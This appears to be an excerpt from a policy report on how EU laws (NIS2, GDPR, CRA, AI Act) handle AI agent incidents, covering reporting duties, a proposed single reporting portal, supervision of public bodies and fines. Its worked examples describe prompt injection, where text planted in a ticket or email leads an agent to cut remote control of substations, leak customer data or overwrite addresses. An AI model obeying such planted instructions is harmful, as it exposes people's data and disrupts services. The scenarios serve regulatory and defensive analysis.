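| 09:00 | The security team finds the planted text and the transfer of customer data | GDPR: notification by Friday 09:00 |
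| 10:00 | The distributor calls the vendor | None until the vendor has assessed the call |
| 14:00 | The vendor reproduces the attack and confirms the flaw | CRA: early warning by Wednesday 14:00, notification by Friday 14:00 |

The distributor sends its NIS2 reports to its national CSIRT or competent authority, depending on the country. At 03:00 it doesn't know the cause, but it knows that losing 40 substations could have led to severe disruption. By the time the early warning is due, it can add that it suspects a malicious act. The final report is due a month after the notification. A distributor that authorities have identified under the EU's cybersecurity code for electricity may have to report the attack under that code too.

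Under the GDPR, the distributor must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It became aware of the leak six hours after the outage, so this deadline is six hours later than the one for the NIS2 notification. The distributor can leave facts it does not yet have out of its notification to the authority, as long as it supplies them later. If the risk to people is high, as it is when a stranger has a list of homes that depend on medical equipment, the distributor must also tell the customers without undue delay.

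Under the CRA, the vendor reports an actively exploited vulnerability to the CSIRT in its own country through ENISA's platform, and sends a final report within 14 days of a fix being available. It must also warn any other utilities that run the same agent. If the attack is also a severe incident, the vendor must send a second final report within a month of the notification.

The two companies have reported to CSIRTs in different countries, and each CSIRT may know only part of what happened until they share information. That sharing is not always reliable. *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the EU's Court of Auditors recently criticised the EU's response to major cyber incidents, in part because of gaps in information sharing. The distributor should therefore name the agent and its vendor in the NIS2 notification, so that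 officials can connect the reports.

In December 2026, the AI Act does not require an additional report from either company. The model's developer has to consider Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk, but the three-hour loss of remote control would probably not qualify as a serious disruption of infrastructure, because it was reversible.

If the distributor used the same agent only through a website, the CRA would probably not require reports. The vendor would instead be a "processor" under the GDPR, a company that handles personal data on another's behalf, and would have to tell the distributor about a data breach without undue delay.

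### The same attack after December 2027

The NIS2, GDPR and CRA reports stay the same unless legislators change those laws, but somebody also has to work out whether the agent is high-risk under the AI Act. If its only intended purposes are answering tickets and maintaining office servers, it probably is not, in which case Article 73 does not apply, however serious the incident.

The answer may differ if the vendor sold the agent as a safety component for the grid. The distributor would then have to check whether the incident had any of the four results that make one serious. Remote control came back at 05:10, so the disruption was not irreversible. But suppose a storm brings down a cable at 03:30 and firefighters wait 50 minutes for an engineer to drive to the substation and cut the power. If someone suffers serious burns because of the delay, the agent has indirectly caused serious harm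 to health. The vendor would have up to 15 days to report, or ten if the person died.

The leaked file might require a report even if nobody is hurt, because the GDPR's security obligations protect a fundamental right. But the leak alone would not prove that the distributor infringed those obligations, since the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that unauthorised access to data does not by itself show that a company's security was inadequate. The vendor may therefore have to judge whether the distributor, its customer, broke the law, with only part of the evidence and an obvious interest in the answer. Article 73(9) would not remove that task, because the providers it exempts from other reports must still report infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

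If the distributor had given an ordinary agent a safety task in the control room and so become its provider, the distributor rather than the vendor would have to make any Article 73 report.

### The same failure without an attacker

Now suppose that nobody planted anything. The agent misreads a genuine ticket about a slow connection, shuts down the gateway to "reset" it, and attaches the customer file to its reply by mistake. The consequences are the same, but the reporting duties are slightly different:

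| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Attack, December 2026 | Attack, after December 2027 | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Distributor, to its CSIRT or competent authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a month | Same | Still due, without a suspicion of malice |
| GDPR | Distributor, to the data protection authority, and to customers if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority | Same, unless the Digital Omnibus changes it | Still due |
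| CRA | Vendor, to a CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix | Same | Probably falls away |
| AI Act | Provider, to the market surveillance authority | None | Up to 15 days if the agent is high-risk and the incident serious | Same as with an attacker |

An agent's own mistake does not clearly meet either of the CRA's reporting triggers, but the vendor can still report it voluntarily. The GDPR covers accidental disclosure of personal data as well as theft, and the AI Act covers malfunctions.

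Mistakes without an attacker are likely to make up a large share of agent incidents, if the pattern in finance holds for agents. *EU Policy Update* (2026), by CENTR, an association of national internet domain registries, summarises a report by the European financial supervisors on major IT incidents in 2025. System failures or malfunctions caused half of them. If a vendor's agent fails this way at ten utilities, the CRA might not require the vendor to report any of the failures, even though the vendor is best placed to notice the pattern.

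The distributor may not know at first which of the two versions of the night's events happened. It should report based on the facts it has without waiting to find out, because the NIS2 and GDPR deadlines are the same in both. Only the vendor's CRA duty depends heavily on which version happened.

### Common templates for NIS2 reports

The NIS2 Cooperation Group adopted common templates for incident reports on 26 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Network and Information Security Cooperation Group adopted common templates for incident reporting*. A company with subsidiaries in five countries should benefit more than a distributor that operates in one, because it could otherwise face five different forms for the same event. The templates also make a shared portal easier to build, which is why the Commission told member states in February that adopting them was important.

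NIS2 itself does not require a report to mention AI. The closest item is the likely cause, which goes in the final report. There, the distributor should name the agent and its model version, and state that the instruction came from a ticket. If companies describe the same kind of agent failure differently, as "phishing", "software error" or "misuse of an account", ENISA can't count agent incidents in the figures it receives every three months.

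### One European portal or 27 national ones

The Commission's Digital Omnibus bill of November 2025 would go further than templates by adding an Article 23a to NIS2 for a shared reporting portal, called the single-entry point. According to *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a summary by the law firm Kennedys, ENISA would run the portal, which would pass each NIS2 report to the national authorities that receive it today.

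The Commission presented its plans to governments in February, in a document published as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). ENISA would have 18 months from the law's entry into force to build the portal, and would test it separately for each law it covers. The Commission would then assess whether the portal was reliable and kept reports confidential. If the portal failed that assessment, its start could be delayed until 24 months after entry into force. Even if the law entered into force in July 2027, companies would probably not have to use the portal before January 2029.

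In March, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to the whole idea of a single entry point in a joint paper, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that a report is often the start of a request for help, and that companies trust national CSIRTs because they have worked with them for years. They added that most companies operate in only one or a few countries and would gain little from a European portal. The six governments also saw reporting as a national responsibility, and warned that storing information about the vulnerabilities of public and private bodies across 27 countries in one place would be a serious risk to national security.

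The Commission had already partly answered the security objection by suggesting in its presentation that the portal could connect to existing national platforms and work without storing reports centrally. Attackers would then have much less to steal, but someone who took over the portal might still read reports as they passed through, and an outage could stop companies across Europe from reporting by the normal route. The trust objection is harder to assess. A distributor could use a European form and still phone its CSIRT, but a small company in the middle of an attack may prefer to report the incident and speak to its CSIRT in one call.

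The Commission's cost estimates favour a single portal. It estimated that developing one would cost €6 million, plus €500,000 for each law added later. A national platform for two or three laws would cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million to set up, so 27 would cost roughly €4 million to €40 million. National platforms would also need two to four staff each, or 54 to 108 in total, compared with eight at ENISA for the single portal. This comparison overstates the extra cost of national portals, because some countries already have them. Luxembourg's regulator, for example, has built an open-source platform that it plans to use for NIS2 and GDPR reports.

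Cyprus, which chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2026, proposed an alternative based on the six governments' ideas. In the version of 11 June, described in the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital): Presidency note* (2026), ENISA would run an information point, a website that tells companies what they must report, where and how. Each country would set up its own national entry point and try to make it work with the others. ENISA would also develop open-source software that countries could use for this. Pisonero Hernández's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* attributes the software idea to Estonia. More than a dozen governments supported the compromise on incident reporting, but the Council did not approve a position on the whole bill in June. DIGITALEUROPE reported that a group led by Germany asked for more time.

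The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October under Ireland's presidency (ST 14756/2026). It rejected the European portal in favour of national ones, White writes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The mandate keeps the European information point and adds provisions on harmonised and cross-border notification, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

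The European Parliament has yet to adopt its position, and talks with the Council can start only when it does. Its committees on industry and civil liberties published a joint draft report in June. The draft asks for guidance on interpreting the main NIS2 duties in the same way everywhere, which could help determine whether an agent's mistake is an incident. CENTR (2026) judged in July that Parliament was inclined to keep the Commission's European portal. In a joint industry letter in June, before the draft appeared, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wrote that Parliament had given itself until February 2027. The Irish presidency's aim of a final agreement by the end of 2026 is therefore out of reach.

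The Commission's portal does not include AI Act reports. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), Luxembourg's regulator listed the laws the portal would cover, including NIS2, the GDPR, DORA and the electricity code, and asked for the AI Act to be added. The regulator supervises both NIS2 and parts of the AI Act, so it would receive two reports on the same incident. A draft mandate from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lists the AI Act in its title among the laws to be amended, but that alone does not bring AI Act incident reports into a national portal. The Cypriot text let countries give their entry points additional tasks, which might allow a country to include AI Act reports on its own.

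### What a shared portal would save

On the Tuesday in the example, the distributor has to send three NIS2 reports and one GDPR notification. A shared portal would let it enter its name, the times and a description of the event once, but the distributor would still have to apply two legal tests and meet two sets of deadlines. The authorities also need different facts. A CSIRT can use the outside address and the text of the planted instruction to warn other companies, while a data protection authority needs to know how many people the leak affects and what the file contained. A market surveillance authority would want evidence that the agent caused the harm.

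The vendor would also still have to file its own reports, because no portal can combine the duties of two companies that have different information. Financial market participants warn in *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting*, a Risk.net article, that the portal would not necessarily simplify their obligations. CENTR prefers national portals but concedes that they would not fix inconsistent deadlines either.

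A portal is still worth having, because retyping reports at four in the morning leads to mistakes, and two authorities that receive different times for the same event will ask questions. It could also help by showing the distributor which laws might apply, although ENISA's information point could do that for much less money and without collecting sensitive data.

The proposed change to the GDPR would probably save more work than the portal. Under the Cypriot text, companies would have to notify the authority only of breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. If the agent emailed one customer's bill to a neighbour, the distributor would normally no longer need to report it. But the authority would hear about fewer small leaks, and a run of them by the same agent at different companies might be the first sign of a flaw. In the example, the customer file is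 clearly high-risk, so the distributor would still have to notify the authority, but by 09:00 on Saturday instead of Friday, which is further from the NIS2 deadline.

Aligning the deadlines and definitions more closely would reduce the work of legal assessment, which a portal would not do. The six governments and DIGITALEUROPE want this, though they disagree about the portal. But the Cypriot text had already softened its article on the subject from a "unified approach" to "further harmonisation".

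The distributor can avoid much of the repeated work now by keeping a single incident record. It would hold the times, the affected systems and data, the agent's version, the text the agent read and a note of who assessed each fact. Staff could fill in every form from that record and send the vendor the relevant part when it asks what the agent did.

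## Public bodies, supervisors and penalties

An authority that learns of an agent's failure from an incident report can inspect the organisation that ran the agent, order changes and often impose a fine. NIS2 does not cover all public bodies, and it treats those it does cover differently from companies at almost every step.

### Ministries, regions and towns

NIS2 covers central government bodies whatever their size. It covers a regional body only if a risk assessment shows that disrupting its services could significantly affect critical social or economic activities. It covers local bodies only if their member state decides to include them.

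The European Union defines a public administration entity fairly narrowly. The body must serve the general interest without being industrial or commercial, and depend mainly on public money or public control. It must also have the power to make decisions that affect people's or companies' rights to move, trade or invest across borders. Courts, parliaments and central banks do not count. A public hospital usually lacks that decision-making power, and a town-owned electricity company is commercial, so NIS2 covers the hospital as a healthcare provider and the electricity company as an energy company. This classification affects which penalties they face.

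The directive also excludes public bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement. A police force's agent for searching case files is therefore outside NIS2, even if it can read far more sensitive material than an agent at the tax office. States may also exempt companies that work only for these bodies, such as a contractor that hosts the agent for the police. Under a recital, NIS2 still applies to a ministry if only a small part of its work touches on these fields.

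### The same agent in two town halls

Two hypothetical towns of 30,000 people, one on each side of the Dutch-German border, buy the same agent. It reads residents' emails, books appointments and corrects addresses in the town's records.

The Dutch town is an essential entity because the Dutch law implementing NIS2, which took effect on 15 August 2026, gives that status to municipalities, provinces and water boards whatever their size (Gemeente.nu, *Cyberbeveiligingswet van kracht*, 2026). The town must register with the national cybersecurity centre and manage the risks from the agent, including those from its supplier and its access rights. If a sentence planted in an email makes the agent overwrite 4,000 addresses, the town probably has to send an early warning within 24 hours.

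The German town has none of these duties under the national act. According to Euro Security's *NIS-2 implementation* (2025), the act that parliament passed in November 2025 sets requirements for certain companies and the federal administration. The government's bill, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025), said that states and municipalities would not have to spend more. In evidence to the Bundestag in October 2025, the expert Sabine Griebsch called the omission of municipalities a critical gap. A German state could still impose similar duties on its towns through its own law.

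The GDPR narrows the difference by requiring both towns to secure residents' data and report breaches. It would not apply if the agent took down a public website that held no personal data.

Leaving towns out saves money for councils with two or three IT staff, but their risk is not small. ENISA's 2026 assessment of critical sectors puts public administrations in a "risk zone", where a sector's importance exceeds its security maturity, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA identifies risk zone sectors in EU cybersecurity assessment*. The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law* reports that public administrations also accounted for 38 percent of the incidents ENISA recorded in the year to June 2025. Neither finding separates local from central government.

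### ENISA's rule for its own staff

The EU's own institutions are covered by Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2023/2841, not NIS2. The regulation requires them to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents to CERT-EU, their shared security team.

ENISA, which falls under that regulation, also adopted an internal AI policy in April and published it in June (ENISA, 2026). Under the policy, the agency will in principle use only AI systems that count as minimal or low risk under the AI Act. High-risk systems need explicit authorisation. Contractors and outside experts who work for the agency must also follow the policy.

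An agent with administrator rights is often not high-risk under the AI Act, so a ban on high-risk systems would often not keep it out. Other parts of ENISA's policy would do more to stop it. ENISA lists six permitted uses, including research, simple office tasks and help with writing code. Anyone who wants to use AI for something else must submit a request describing the purpose, the data, the tool and the risks. Staff may enter sensitive information only into models that the Commission runs internally, and a person must check and test any AI-generated code.

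An agent that patched ENISA's servers at night would therefore need special approval, although ENISA wrote in July that providers of critical services might be forced to adopt autonomous patching. A ministry looking for rules to copy would probably gain more from the closed list of uses than from the ban on high-risk systems.

### Buying an agent with public money

Article 5 of the CRA requires member states to ensure that buyers in public procurement consider whether a product meets the CRA's security requirements and how well its manufacturer can handle vulnerabilities. The article refers to the EU's procurement rules for both public authorities and utilities, so it can also affect an electricity distributor that has to buy through tenders.

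The duty to consider compliance will matter most for older agents, which vendors may keep selling after the CRA's main deadline. Say the Dutch town receives two bids in 2028, one for an agent that meets the CRA's requirements and one for an older agent that does not have to. The town may still buy the older agent, but it must consider the difference, for example by awarding points for security.

Article 5 does not help if both agents run only on the vendor's website and fall outside the CRA. The town then has to rely on its contract. It should put its demands, such as access to the agent's logs, in the tender, because procurement law restricts how far a public buyer can change a contract after awarding it. A private company that forgets to ask for the logs can renegotiate more freely.

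### Registers and rights assessments

From 2 December 2027, the AI Act will add two duties that fall mainly on public bodies. Before using a high-risk system listed in Annex III, a public authority must register that use in an EU database under Article 49. The authority may not use a system that the provider has not registered. Article 27 requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how such a system could affect fundamental rights. Banks that use AI to assess creditworthiness must do so too.

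A town whose agent recommends who should receive housing benefit would have to describe:

- how the agent fits into the town's procedure, and how long and how often the town will use it;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer;
- how staff will oversee it;
- what the town will do if harm occurs, including how residents can complain.

The town then sends the results to the market surveillance authority. If the town later connects the agent to tax records, it has to update the assessment. Updates could be frequent with an agent, because each new tool may change what the agent can find out about a resident.

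Both duties have an exception for critical infrastructure. Providers register those systems at national level, presumably because a public list would help attackers, and operators do not have to assess the effect on rights. A town-owned electricity distributor might have to assess an agent that sorts job applications but not one that opens circuit breakers. The exception is reasonable as long as the danger is mainly physical, but harder to defend if an agent chooses which districts lose power in a shortage, because some residents depend on medical equipment at home.

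The AI Act applies directly in every member state, so these duties are the same in both countries. The German town will have to assess how its benefits agent affects residents' rights, but its duty to restrict the agent's account will come mainly from data protection law.

### Who supervises an agent

| Law | Authority | Whom it supervises |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | National cybersecurity or sector authority | The entity that runs the agent, and any vendor or host that NIS2 covers |
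| CRA | National market surveillance authority | The agent's manufacturer |
| AI Act | National market surveillance authority, and the AI Office for general-purpose models | The agent's provider and deployer, and the model's developer |
| GDPR | Data protection authority | The organisation responsible for the personal data, and any vendor that processes it |

A single law can involve more than one authority. In the Netherlands, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure supervises municipalities and provinces under NIS2, while the environment and transport inspectorate supervises water boards. If a town and a water board shared an agent, both inspectorates could examine the same account. When a product is also a high-risk AI system, the CRA avoids one overlap by making the AI Act's market surveillance authority responsible under both laws.

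A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, states that supervision under different laws should not lead to overlaps or inconsistent interpretations, but it does not appoint a lead authority. NIS2 requires its authorities to work closely with data protection authorities on incidents that expose personal data, and to alert them if they find a failing that could lead to a notifiable breach.

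Supervision is also harder when an essential entity and its provider are in different countries. NIS2 places cloud and managed service providers under the jurisdiction of the country where they have their main EU establishment. If the electricity distributor is in Poland and the company hosting its agent is based in Ireland, the Polish authority can inspect the distributor but must ask its Irish counterpart to inspect the host. The Irish authority may refuse only on limited grounds, such as national security. But Ireland was one of four states still without a NIS2 law in July 2026, and an authority cannot enforce duties that its own country has not enacted. The European Commission has proposed giving ENISA a stronger role in coordinating the supervision of companies that operate across borders, but that would not solve this problem.

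Supervisors of public bodies face a conflict of interest, because one part of the state has to check another. NIS2 requires them to be operationally independent of the bodies they supervise. In Germany, the BSI belongs to the Interior Ministry's portfolio but is also the central point of contact for cybersecurity in the federal administration. The government's bill addressed this by requiring the BSI to base its work for the ministries on scientific and technical knowledge. This gives some protection, but an official who found that the Interior Ministry's own agent had excessive access might still feel pressure from the ministry.

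### What a supervisor can do

A supervisor can inspect an essential entity at any time, including through random checks, but it normally acts against an important entity only after receiving evidence that the entity has broken the rules. For an essential entity, the supervisor can also order regular audits and an extra one after a significant incident, scan systems for weaknesses and demand documents. For the distributor's agent, it might ask for the register of access rights, last month's logs and proof that the off switch works. The distributor normally pays for an audit by an independent body.

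If the supervisor finds that the agent can delete the backups, it can issue a warning or a binding instruction to remove that permission by a certain date. It can also order the distributor to stop a practice, to tell customers about a threat or to publish details of the breach, and it can appoint a monitoring officer for a fixed period. Before taking most measures, it must share its preliminary findings and give the distributor time to respond. It can skip that step if it has to act immediately to prevent or respond to an incident, as it might if the agent were still sending out customer data.

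The supervisor has stronger powers if an essential entity ignores its orders and then misses a final deadline. It can suspend a certificate or licence, or request the suspension, and it can ask a court or other competent body to bar the chief executive temporarily from managing the company. Both measures end once the entity complies. It is hard to imagine a supervisor suspending the licence of a district's only electricity distributor, so the threat to the chief executive is more credible. Supervisors cannot use either measure against public administration entities.

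### How large the fines can be

| Law | Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Risk management or reporting, by an essential entity | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| NIS2 | The same, by an important entity | At least €7 million or 1.4% |
| CRA | Security requirements or a manufacturer's main duties | €15 million or 2.5% |
| AI Act | Most duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
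| AI Act | Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% |
| GDPR | Security of personal data or breach notification | €10 million or 2% |
| GDPR | Basic principles of data protection | €20 million or 4% |

The percentages refer to worldwide annual turnover, and the higher of the two figures normally applies. "At least" means a state may set a higher maximum under NIS2. For an independent distributor with a turnover of €90 million, 2 percent is €1.8 million, so the maximum would be €10 million. If the distributor belonged to a group with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, because NIS2 counts the turnover of the whole undertaking.

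The AI Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover, so a vendor with a turnover of €4 million would risk at most €120,000 for breaching its high-risk duties. The CRA has no such rule, but authorities cannot fine a small manufacturer for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning. The AI Act's list of fines, as adopted in 2024, does not cover the rights assessment under Article 27, so the penalty for a town that skips the assessment depends on national law.

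Supervisors have to consider how serious a breach was, how long it lasted, whether the entity was negligent and what it did to limit the damage. Failing to report a significant incident always counts as serious, as does ignoring a binding instruction. A distributor that reports its agent's mistake on time and restricts the agent's account permissions the same week is in a much better position than one that waits for the audit.

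### One fine for one leak

If an agent sends out customers' data, the distributor may be in breach of both NIS2 and the GDPR. Under Article 35 of NIS2, the NIS2 authority cannot fine the distributor for the conduct behind the leak if a data protection authority has already fined it for the same conduct. The NIS2 authority can still order the distributor to fix the agent's permissions.

Article 35 protects the distributor only from a second fine for the same conduct. If the distributor also failed to report that the agent had cut off 40 substations, the NIS2 authority could probably fine it separately for that. Article 35 also does not apply when the NIS2 authority acts first, though the general EU principle against punishing someone twice may still help. The agent's vendor can still be penalised under the CRA. The AI Act only requires authorities to take earlier fines for the same act into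 account.

Under NIS2, each member state decides whether authorities can fine public administration entities. That choice does not cover a public hospital that falls under NIS2 as a healthcare provider. The AI Act and the GDPR give states a similar choice for "public authorities and bodies", which is a broader category, so a state could exempt that hospital from fines under those laws but not under NIS2.

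A decent argument for sparing public bodies fines is that a fine on a town takes money from the budget that would pay for fixing its agent. But a public body that faces neither a fine nor the suspension of its managers can ignore an instruction with few consequences beyond bad publicity. The German government conceded in its bill that its earlier internal rules, most of which had no statutory force, had not effectively raised security across the federal administration.

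### Late national laws

By May 2026, four of the 27 member states had not written NIS2 into national law, according to Cullen International's *How are EU member states transposing NIS2* (2026). The Dutch law has since taken effect, which appears to leave only France, Ireland and Spain without one.

The European Commission's *Commission calls on 23 Member States to fully transpose the NIS2 Directive* (2024) announced the first formal notices in November 2024, six weeks after the deadline. The Commission sent a second warning in May 2025, to 19 states according to Euronews' *Eight EU countries still missing cyber rules for critical sectors*. In July 2026, it took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's Court of Justice and asked for a lump sum and daily penalties. Any penalty would fall on the state, not on its power companies or towns. The Record notes that states rarely pay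 such penalties, because they usually pass the law while the case is pending and the Commission then withdraws the case.

France's National Assembly has since adopted the country's bill at first reading, by 464 votes to 64 on 17 November, according to Reynaud (2026) in *Loi Résilience et NIS2*. The bill covers about 15,000 organisations, including local authorities and companies. Olivier (2026), in *Cyberattaques à répétition*, puts the number at more than 18,000. Ireland's responsible minister expected to finish by the end of 2026.

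A cybersecurity law can take effect before supervisors know which organisations to supervise, and they can hardly ask about an AI agent at a company they have not yet identified. Two days before the Dutch law took effect, only 2,942 of the 8,000 to 10,000 organisations it covers had registered, according to Monterie (2026), in *Helft organisaties mist deadline registratie Cyberbeveiligingswet (NIS2)*.

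In December 2026, an authority acting against an organisation over its agent's security would mostly have to rely on NIS2, DORA or the GDPR, because the AI Act's high-risk duties and the CRA's design duties do not apply yet. Outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether an authority has done so, because NIS2 does not require authorities to publish their warnings and instructions, and an order to reduce an account's permissions need not mention AI.
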